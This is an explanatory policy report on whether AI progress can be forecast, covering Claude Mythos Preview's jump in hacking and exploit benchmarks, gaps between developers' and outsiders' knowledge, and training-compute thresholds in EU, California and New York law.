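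Over such a short period, the choice of date affects the trend. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, 19 days after Opus 4.6 came out. Plotting the model at its April announcement instead of in February makes the rise look gentler.

The score is also uncertain. Anthropic estimated the error by recalculating the index 100 times, using a random 80 percent of the benchmarks each time. The error bars for Mythos Preview were wide because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Anthropic put Mythos 5 at 161.3, with a range of 157.3 to 165.4, which is equivalent to about six months of progress at the old rate.

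*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated from Anthropic's graph that Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher than Opus 4.6. That was roughly six months of normal progress in two months, which would put the model about four months ahead of schedule in general ability.

### Human research or a bigger model

Anthropic concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research. It interviewed the people responsible, who said that the AI models available at the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the research details were sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information.

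This explanation eases the concern that AI is speeding up its own development, but not the concern about forecasting. A trend line already includes the effect of past research advances, so it stays accurate as long as new ones come at a similar rate and size. An unusually large advance breaks the trend, and outsiders usually learn of it only when the model appears.

In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz placed more emphasis on the model's size. Mythos Preview is larger than Anthropic's Opus models, so it should score higher than an Opus model released at the same time. Mowshowitz thought the result was roughly what one would expect from the extra size and the time that had passed. But he considered the ability to use such a large model well to be new.

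The two explanations are compatible, since the research may have made the larger model work. They differ in what Anthropic could have known beforehand. A company that plans a much larger run can forecast a lower loss, and probably better average performance. Outsiders could not make that forecast because Anthropic did not publish the model's size or training compute. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites a speculative estimate of 10^27 FLOP, which is roughly in line with the long-run trend in training compute.

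### How far ahead it was in hacking

The slope ratio measures general ability. For hacking, the best estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It combines about fifteen hacking tests into a single score, the Cyber-ECI, and compares each model with a straight line through the results since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the line (90 percent interval, 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

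These intervals overlap, but individual tests show a clearer gap. Most of the tests in the index measure exploit development, and Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in that skill. On ExploitGym, a set of 898 flaws that developers had already fixed, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 with the intended flaw and Opus 4.6 on 15, according to Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. (Anthropic ran both models itself.)

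Another test in the same report had a less dramatic result. The models tried to steal simulated funds by exploiting 12 recent flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that handle cryptocurrency. Mythos Preview took 35 million dollars, about 75 percent more than the next-best model. That gain is less than one doubling, on a measure that had been doubling about every month. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12 flaws, but the dollar total depends heavily on a few valuable targets.

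AISI tested the model independently and reported the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. As on ExploitBench, a moderate gain in steps completed was enough to move from no model finishing to one finishing sometimes.

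AISI then received a newer checkpoint, which completed the network simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, of industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done that before, including the earlier checkpoint, which had got stuck. Neither simulation had defenders or penalised the model for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected organisation.

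AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compares the results with a trend in time horizons, meaning the length of hacking task a model can complete with 80 percent reliability. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did substantially better than either rate predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

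AISI's tests could show that Mythos Preview was above the trend but not how far above, because the model completed all six of the longest tasks every time, even with a tight limit on computation.

The jump seems to have been smaller outside hacking. AISI calculated from METR's data that the time horizon for software tasks was doubling every 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and every 4.0 months with it. But METR was also running short of difficult tasks by then, so its suite might have missed a large jump.

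### Finding flaws

The evidence on vulnerability discovery is weaker. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May. The increase looks like the effect of Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, and organisations that spend far more on looking for flaws will find more with almost any good model.

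Carlini and colleagues made a fairer comparison by holding the effort fixed. They gave several models one attempt at each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash each could cause. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each caused between 250 and 275 crashes in the two mildest grades, compared with 595 for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview also caused ten crashes in the most serious grade, while the other two caused none. On a later version of the test, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 got some result on 80 percent of targets and Opus 4.8 on 38.5 percent.

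These results suggest that the ability to find flaws roughly doubled for the same number of attempts, but they do not show whether it doubled for the same money. *Claude Mythos #3* notes that Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.6 but used about a fifth as many tokens on a web-search test, so the total cost was about the same. The cost comparison could be different for finding flaws.

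Mythos also scanned the 178,000 lines of code in curl, a data-transfer program that runs in most phones, cars and televisions. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described the results in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). The scan reported five "confirmed" security flaws. Stenberg's team accepted one, of low severity, and judged three to be false alarms and one an ordinary bug. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was much better at finding flaws than earlier tools, and called the excitement about it mainly marketing.

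Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so the easier flaws were gone by the time Mythos Preview searched the code. Still, by late May the project had a record 12 confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting publication halfway through a release cycle. Good reports had begun arriving in large numbers around March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so other models were probably responsible for many of them.

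The curl scan is good evidence that the improvement in finding flaws was modest on well-tested code, but it is little evidence about exploit development. Epoch AI thought the model's main advantages for defenders might be fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws are serious. Stenberg also found few false alarms among the ordinary bugs in the report.

### Three doubts about the jump

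The version of Mythos Preview that partners received in April was much stronger at hacking than an early checkpoint that several testers had used. Some people argued in the spring that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI found that this was nearly true of the early checkpoint. In AISI's network simulation, for example, GPT-5.5 and the early checkpoint each finished 3 of 10 attempts. Test results from an unfinished model can therefore be out of date by the time the finished one is available.

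Ramez Naam offered a different reason for doubt. According to *Claude Mythos #3*, he converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's public scale and found that Claude models had gone from well behind OpenAI's to slightly ahead. On this view, Anthropic caught up, but the field as a whole did not accelerate. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether the analysis was meaningful, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that at least one older score on Naam's graph doesn't match the public figure.

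Even if the conversion is sound, its importance depends on the question. A government that wants to know when any company will reach a certain ability should look at the best models across all companies, but comparing Mythos Preview with earlier Claude models is better for judging how far a developer's next model might depart from its own record. Naam's objection also concerns general ability. The Cyber-ECI trend includes models from several companies, and Mythos Preview was still about seven months ahead of it.

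Sceptics' best evidence came from the next Claude model, Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* places it "almost exactly on the line" from before the jump, and Opus 4.8 was on the old trend too. But both belong to a series of smaller models than Mythos, so they do not rule out a real jump. Opus 5 later scored 162.1, above the old trend and indistinguishable from Mythos 5. Anthropic did not see this as a further acceleration, though it called the picture inconclusive.

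Together these results fit a one-time step better than a permanently steeper line. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* explored the steeper line, while calling it unlikely. It converted the jump into a time horizon of 87 hours for Mythos Preview and worked out what would follow if the horizon then doubled every month. By the end of 2026, models could complete tasks that take a person more than five years. METR's November figure of about a working week was far below that, even allowing for its change of tasks.

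### What was foreseeable

Rapid improvement in hacking was foreseeable. AISI had tracked it since 2023 and already knew it was speeding up. Scott Alexander, quoted in *Claude Mythos #3*, pointed out that scores on the hacking test Cybench had risen from 17 to 100 percent over eighteen months. Someone extending the trend would have expected a model this capable around November 2026 based on Epoch AI's central estimate, or between July 2026 and May 2027 based on the full interval.

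Anthropic, by contrast, did not anticipate in its safety policy that hacking would be the reason to hold a model back. Version 3.0, released on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, dropped the previous version's references to cyber operations without explaining why, as Williams and Freund noted in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. They suggested that Anthropic might have come to think such risks were unlikely to be catastrophic. The previous version had only placed cyber operations under "active assessment" and set no formal threshold for them, so dropping the references did not remove a limit that would have applied to the model.

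Anthropic staff began using an early version of the model on the day the new policy appeared, but no evidence connects the two events. Anthropic decided to withhold the model after seeing what it could do in tests, and stated that the policy did not require it to do so.

The jump in exploit development might have been partly foreseeable with better tests. Two successes in several hundred attempts gave forecasters almost nothing to extrapolate from. They would have learned more from a test with graded steps. When Cheng, Lucas and colleagues ran older models on ExploitBench, all of them could trigger the flaws, but only models from Opus 4.6 onwards made any progress on the harder steps. An evaluator with this test in February would have known that models had started to progress on those steps, though not how fast. But ExploitBench did not exist until May, and no public exploit test in April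 was hard enough for Mythos Preview.

The date was the hardest part to foresee. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* admits that its author completely failed to anticipate the jump, despite having speculated about the pace of progress in an article shortly before. A government that planned to start a six-month programme of defences in May, to be ready by the date the trend implied, would not yet have begun when Anthropic announced the model.

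## Whether developers are surprised or only outsiders

When most people first heard of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, Anthropic's staff had already been using an early version for six weeks. An ability that surprises the public may therefore not surprise its developer. Whether it does matters for policy, because a law can make a company share only what it has already found out.

### Four kinds of surprise

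- Nobody could have predicted the ability. No method available before training would have given the right answer, perhaps because chance decided it, as when identical training runs produced different skills.
- The developer could have predicted it but did not look. Smaller models already showed signs of the ability, and nobody ran the test that would have revealed them.
- The developer knew and outsiders did not.
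- Experts knew and the public was not following. Anyone could have read the evidence, but few people had.

People can also overlook what a model can do when it is already public. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, the programmer Willison (2026) describes reassuring an audience in September 2026 that only people could design an enjoyable game so far. Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September. In October Willison told it to make a dull strategy game a lot more fun, and after the model had worked for 12 hours, the game was deeply entertaining. Willison follows new models very closely but found this out only about a month after the release.

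### How to tell them apart

The best evidence of whether a developer was surprised is a forecast it wrote down before training. For example, a developer might predict that its next model will solve between 20 and 35 percent of a set of hacking exercises. If the model solves 30 percent, only outsiders could be surprised by the result, but if it solves 70 percent, the developer was surprised too.

Researchers can then look for a method that would have predicted 70 percent from the smaller models. If they find one that also works for other abilities, the developer could have known. The method has to work for other abilities because anyone who tries enough methods in hindsight will find one that gives the right number. Ruan and colleagues provided evidence of this sort when they showed that several abilities of public models that people had called emergent were predictable from weaker models.

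A company that doesn't want rivals to read its forecasts could give them to an auditor before a training run and publish them later. OpenAI said in 2023 that it planned to register predictions before large training runs. Without such a record, people have to rely on what developers say afterwards. Developers have reasons to misstate how surprised they were, since a company may want to seem in control of its technology or amazed by how good it is.

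It is easier to tell whether the public was just not following AI progress. Researchers can ask experts and a sample of the public the same question, then compare their answers with the outcome.

### The case for an information gap

OpenAI worked on GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in March 2023, so it had the model by about September 2022. When ChatGPT reached the public that November, running on the older GPT-3.5, OpenAI's staff were already working with GPT-4.

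The gap may now be wider. More than two dozen sources told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources are anonymous and the article gives no measurements, but some results are public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems.

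Willison and other ordinary users first tried a version of Mythos Preview, with the hacking skills blocked, in June, more than three months after Anthropic's staff began using the model. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, outsiders would miss most of a doubling during a delay of that length. Trend lines usually plot models by release date, so even a perfect extrapolation predicts when an ability will reach the public, which is later than when it first exists.

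Outsiders have also lacked access to training loss, the figure that developers forecast best. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI first compared its own models' losses in public in November 2026. The losses were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for more recent models. The GPT-4 figure became public more than three and a half years after the GPT-4 report.

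All this shows that developers learn about a model's abilities before everyone else does, but not that they predicted them. An employee who tries a new model months before customers do can still be just as surprised by its abilities.

### A goal compared with a forecast

OpenAI's "automated research intern" looks like better evidence of foresight. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive said on a livestream in October 2025 that the company was on course for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) declared the first target met on 6 September 2026. The announcement gave just over ten months' notice to anyone who watched the livestream and believed it.

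But meeting a goal is weaker evidence of foresight than a correct forecast, because success partly reflects effort. A company can move staff and computing power towards a goal until it gets there. A forecast also needs a probability. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes Altman's original wording, "we think it is plausible", which gives no probability and would have been hard to call wrong whatever happened.

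Who judges the result also matters. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and judged its own success. The definition covers well-defined research tasks done under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But when OpenAI discussed how often people had to help, the longest tasks it covered would take a person four to eight hours. Over half of the agents' successes on those tasks needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI described its measurements as preliminary.

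Some support for the claim predates September. In July 2026, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that GPT-5.6 would be preferable to a human research intern for most tasks, according to The Information's *Nvidia's New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*. But that is another insider's opinion, not an independent test.

OpenAI could have turned the goal into a forecast by saying in October 2025 that its agents had, for example, a 70 percent chance of completing half of a fixed set of three-day research tasks without help by September 2026, with outsiders marking the results. Anyone could then have scored the prediction and, after a few more like it, judged how reliable OpenAI's expectations are.

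Goals are still useful to a regulator because they show where a company is putting its effort, but they don't help predict abilities the company isn't aiming for. Anthropic, for example, says it did not set out to train Mythos Preview's hacking skills.

### Evidence that insiders are surprised too

Several statements describe developers finding an ability after a model existed. In its April 2026 system card, Anthropic wrote that early signs during training suggested Mythos Preview would have very strong general capabilities. It was worried enough to hold its first 24-hour internal review before letting staff use the model widely. But it said it saw the leap in hacking ability during testing. Anthropic had some warning that the model would be strong, but apparently much less about which skill would cause the most trouble.

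OpenAI had a similar experience that summer. On 7 August it found preliminary evidence that Astra, then in development, might have "critical" cyber capabilities as its safety policy defines them. It then required staff to run the model only in more secure research environments. The looser restrictions until then suggest that OpenAI had not been confident the ability was coming. Or it may have thought the ability likely but not wanted the burden of extra security until it had evidence.

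Mills reports that recent breakthroughs at both companies have shocked researchers there. This is weaker evidence of unpredictability than it sounds, because a researcher on one team may know little about what another team expects from its next training run, so some of the shock could come from an information gap within the company.

The loss figures that OpenAI published in November are more telling. According to Faisal, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics began to emerge in models with a loss below 0.8. OpenAI could probably forecast when a model would reach 0.8. Knowing what such a model would be able to do is another matter, and Pachocki identified the threshold only after models had crossed it. (The figures were part of a proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, with perplexity as the shared measure,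 as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported.)

Without earlier forecasts for comparison, these accounts can't show whether the abilities were unpredictable or the developers hadn't tried to predict them. But the accounts do make it hard to believe that developers foresee everything and keep it to themselves.

### Recorded forecasts and what happened

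In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered predictions from 169 superforecasters and specialists on risks including AI, climate change and nuclear war. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared them with the predictions. For four questions about AI, this is the probability each group had given to the result that occurred:

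| Result by mid-2025 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The domain experts did better on every question, so knowing the field helped. But they didn't expect these results either. They thought each one less likely than not, and they gave the olympiad medal, which AI systems achieved in July 2025, less than one chance in eleven.

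Four questions are a small sample, and they aren't independent, since faster AI progress in general would produce all four errors. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, whose accuracy would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants. The superforecasters' errors on AI therefore don't show that they are bad at forecasting in general. But individual participants did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

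Later surveys by the same institute have erred in the same direction. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis. This happened in 2026, about a year after the survey. That is consistent with the forecast, but 60 percent spread evenly over 15 years is only about 4 percent a year.

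A survey from spring 2026 gives the clearest example of an information gap. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May and asked for the longest 80 percent time horizon that any model would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview.

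The model that nearly reached the level experts had forecast for December already existed before the survey began. Anthropic had announced it, so respondents could have known about it, but METR hadn't yet published its measurement. The experts' median forecast also implies a doubling about every seven months, which was METR's original estimate. METR's more recent data already showed faster growth by then, so part of the error came from relying on an old trend, not from secrecy.

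The three groups differed much more about the longer term. The median superforecaster expected a model to complete eight-hour tasks at 80 percent reliability by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. In the earlier tournament the superforecasters had been more sceptical than the experts, so neither of these two groups is reliably the better one to follow.

None of these results separates developers' staff from other experts. The expert panel includes industry leaders, but its published medians combine their forecasts with those of academics, economists and policy researchers. The best comparison of staff with the public is Anthropic's own. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91 percent of Anthropic's staff and 39 percent of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of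 the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of US workers.

Park (2026), in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the survey, adds that 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees answered in August, and that the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. Their expectations may therefore differ more because they extrapolate from different experience than because the public hasn't noticed how good current models are. Among people who use AI at work, 26 percent of US adults said that AI cuts the time a task takes to a quarter or less, compared with 59 percent of Anthropic's staff. Most people see AI only in daily use, and VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, called the technology "underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory".

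The staff may be wrong. People who expect AI to advance quickly are more likely to take a job at an AI company, and many of them stand to gain if it does. Nobody can score their answers yet because the deadline is 2030. However, anyone who counts the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a Nobel-level discovery would say that AI met the target within about three months. When pollsters repeated the question in September, the share of adults expecting such a discovery had risen from 39 to 44 percent.

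The evidence supports the view that developers know what existing models can do weeks or months before outsiders. It gives much less reason to think that developers know, before training, which dangerous abilities a model will have. The best-placed forecasters using public data have also been wrong about the pace of progress, as Cotra and the AI Futures Project both acknowledged in 2026.

### What each kind of surprise calls for

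If developers know what to expect and outsiders don't, a duty to disclose will help. OpenAI, for example, thinks the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards AI systems that build their own successors. It also wants to protect security and trade secrets, so a practical rule might require companies to send test results to a regulator and publish a summary.

Such a duty needs to start when staff begin using a model, because some insiders want to keep the most capable models inside the companies. A duty that started at public release would never apply to those models, and the information gap would grow as long as companies kept improving them.

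Disclosure gives defenders a limited amount of extra time. If Anthropic had told a regulator everything it knew about Mythos Preview on the first day of internal use, defenders would have gained at most six weeks before the announcement. That would have helped them fix urgent flaws, but it is far too short for a six-month programme of defences.

If a developer could have discovered an important ability but didn't look for it, disclosure would produce an honest report that omits it. A duty to run particular tests, during and after training, would do more. If the facts are already public but few people are following them, publishing another document will probably not change that. A government would do better to employ people to read what is already published and brief ministers on it.

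Real unpredictability calls for keeping time and protection in reserve for abilities that nobody has forecast, and for the power to respond quickly. A developer might secure a new model as if it were more dangerous than expected until tests show otherwise. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra give some idea of how much a quick response disrupts research. In the week after 7 August, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but researchers made up about 85 percent of the loss by moving work to other models. Most of the computing power therefore stayed in use, though the figures don't show whether the replacement work was as valuable.

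## Training-compute thresholds in law

A law about powerful AI models has to define which models it covers, preferably before they are finished. The European Union, California and New York do this by setting a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer.

A developer can check whether a planned model will exceed a threshold by using the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter per token. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text would use about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the European threshold of 10^25. An outsider can estimate training compute from the hardware instead. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculated in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, about 1,000 of these chips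 would take a year to perform 10^25 FLOP.

A developer therefore needs to forecast only its own compute use, which it has to plan anyway to book the chips. This is easier than forecasting the model's loss. When a legislature writes a threshold into law, it makes the harder forecast that danger begins somewhere near that number of operations.

### The rules in December 2026

The EU's AI Act imposes special duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, if a model's training used more than 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. A code of practice fills in the details.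 *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, counts pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data towards the compute total.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. Recital 112, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, explains that developers allocate compute in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will reach the threshold. Suppose a company commits in January to a run of 10^26 FLOP that starts on 1 March and lasts 100 days. At a steady pace, the run will pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold around 10 March, but on a plain reading of the law the two weeks begin in January.

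The Act allows for the presumption to be wrong in either direction. A provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, using criteria such as the quality of the training data and the number of users.

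California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, gives a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, including compute for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model on which it "intends to use" that much compute. It must then report critical safety incidents and publish basic information about each new frontier model by the time the model is released. If its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, it must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. It doesn't have to announce planned training runs, so California's threshold provides less advance warning than the EU's.

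New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments the following March, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word, including the 10^26 threshold and the phrase "intends to use". It also replaces a compute-based test for large developers with California's revenue test, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Large developers will have to file a disclosure statement before they develop a frontier model in the state, but the statement covers the company's ownership and contacts, not the size of its next model.

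### Choosing whom to examine

A tax office might audit everyone who earns above a threshold. To justify this, it only needs to show that audits of high earners find more unpaid tax than audits of people picked at random. It would need much stronger evidence to conclude that everyone below the threshold pays all the tax they owe.

Using a compute threshold to decide which models to examine requires only a rough correlation between compute and risk. Using it to conclude that models below it are safe requires every step in the inference from compute to harm to be strong enough that few dangerous models fall below the threshold.

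Heim and Koessler defend thresholds only as a filter. They describe a similar chain of three correlations, from compute through loss and capabilities to risk. Because none of these correlations is perfect, they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. But compute is easy to measure, and a cloud provider can verify it without seeing the model's design. It can also be estimated before training, whereas dangerous abilities can be tested only once a model exists.

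They would use compute to select models for closer examination, and then use the results to decide which safeguards the developer needs. They would allow some precautions based on compute alone, such as strong security during training, if the developer can drop them when tests show that they are unnecessary. They compare this to an EU law that requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their risks, even though having that many users does not prove that a platform is harmful.

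A compute threshold can be more useful as a filter when abilities are hard to predict. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, argues that more capable models are likely to have dangerous abilities that no existing model has shown. If nobody can say what the next such ability will be, it makes sense to look for it in models larger than any before. The regulator only needs to believe that surprises are more likely in those models.

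### What a loose correlation costs

Suppose there are 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous. A regulator doesn't know which ones, so it examines those with the most training compute. Assume that danger and the logarithm of compute are jointly normally distributed, and that an examination always reveals whether a model is dangerous. The table compares a correlation of 0.9 with one of 0.5.

| Correlation | Models examined | Dangerous models found | Dangerous models missed | Models examined needlessly |
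|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 69 | 31 | 31 |
| 0.9 | 300 | 98 | 2 | 202 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 32 | 68 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 65 | 35 | 235 |

If the regulator picked 100 models at random, it would find about 10 dangerous ones. With the threshold, it finds 32 even when the correlation is loose, so the threshold is well worth having. But 68 dangerous models remain among the 900 that nobody examined. A model below the threshold has a 7.6 percent chance of being dangerous, compared with 10 percent for a model chosen at random, so being below the threshold is very weak evidence of safety.

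With the tight correlation and a lower threshold, only 2 of the 700 unexamined models are dangerous. A regulator might reasonably treat those 700 as safe, although the lower threshold requires it to examine 202 harmless models. With the loose correlation, lowering the threshold by the same amount still leaves 35 dangerous models unexamined.

Nobody has measured the real correlation between compute and danger, but a hypothetical example shows how a chain of strong correlations can easily produce a much weaker one. Heim and Koessler link compute to loss, loss to dangerous abilities, and those abilities to harm. If each of the three links had a correlation of 0.8 and added its own independent noise, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. An overall correlation of 0.9 would require about 0.97 at each link. Compute may predict loss that well within one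 developer's training recipe, but the other two links look much weaker.

None of the three laws declares that smaller models are safe. The EU can designate them individually, and California's legislature wrote into SB 53 that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. But California imposes no duties on such models and only encourages developers to report incidents involving them, so in practice a dangerous model below the threshold gets no more scrutiny there than if the state had declared it safe.

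### Hooker's objection

The best-known criticism is *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), in which the computer scientist Sara Hooker called existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued, in part, that the relationship between compute and performance is changing fast. On one public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

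These comparisons use the number of parameters, which can exaggerate the difference in compute, because developers often train small models on far more text per parameter. They also measure general performance rather than danger. Still, they show that a model can be much better than an older one many times its size, so a dangerous model could fall below a fixed compute threshold.

Hooker also objected that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. To justify a threshold scientifically, a government would have to know roughly how much compute produces a particular danger. Hooker pointed out that policy usually needs precise predictions far in advance, where scaling laws are least reliable. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. One model exceeded it about sixfold, but Hooker saw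 no sign that the models near or above the threshold were clearly riskier than earlier ones.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had neglected the purpose of thresholds and misdescribed the laws that use them. They are right that a threshold can work as a filter even if we don't know how much compute makes a model dangerous. In the example, examining the 100 largest models was useful even though no such amount existed.

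But their reply doesn't settle where to put the line. The regulator in the example needs a rough estimate of the correlation to decide whether finding another 29 or 33 dangerous models is worth 200 more examinations. Examining models above the line shows how many of them are harmless, but the regulator would also have to test a sample of smaller models to learn how many dangerous ones it missed. Hooker's evidence therefore refutes the claim that models below the line are safe and makes placing a filter partly guesswork, but it doesn't show that a filter is useless.

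### A fixed line and a moving frontier

If training compute for the largest models grows fivefold a year, a threshold set at the frontier will equal only a tenth of the largest models' compute after about 17 months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. A regulator that planned to examine a handful of models would have to examine dozens, many of them well behind the best.

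Better methods reduce the compute needed for any given ability. If the amount falls by two-thirds each year, a dangerous ability that first takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP will take less than 10^26 after about 18 months, and a new model could have it without crossing California's threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes falling compute requirements as the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based governance. It adds that developers can stay below a threshold through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

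A fixed threshold can therefore cover more harmless models while missing more dangerous ones. Heim and Koessler acknowledged that it isn't obvious which way a threshold should move. The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which suggests raising the threshold as those models improve. But if the aim is to catch every model that could help someone build a weapon, the fall in compute needed to train such a model is a reason to lower it.

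A threshold that is harder to change has to stay right for longer. The European Commission has the power and the duty to amend its threshold when necessary. California's lawmakers dropped a proposal to let the attorney general adjust the bill's scope, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, which favours measures like compute over tests of a finished model.

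### If pretraining stops driving progress

In January 2025, several companies were reported to be disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, asked what would happen to AI laws if larger pretraining runs stopped producing better models while progress continued by other means. One possible cause was a shortage of text. The world's total stock was estimated at around 300 trillion tokens, and leading models were already using about 15 trillion.

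Caputo argued that regulators would no longer be able to see where progress was coming from by following compute, or to concentrate on a few rich companies. If pretraining reached a ceiling, more companies would catch up to it, then compete through new methods. A compute threshold would cover all of them without showing which had the most dangerous model. The EU's power to designate models individually would not fully solve this, because the Commission would first have to notice the dangerous one among many.

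The size of Claude Mythos Preview suggests that pretraining still matters. But the link between pretraining and progress has weakened, as Caputo feared. GPT-5, for example, used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

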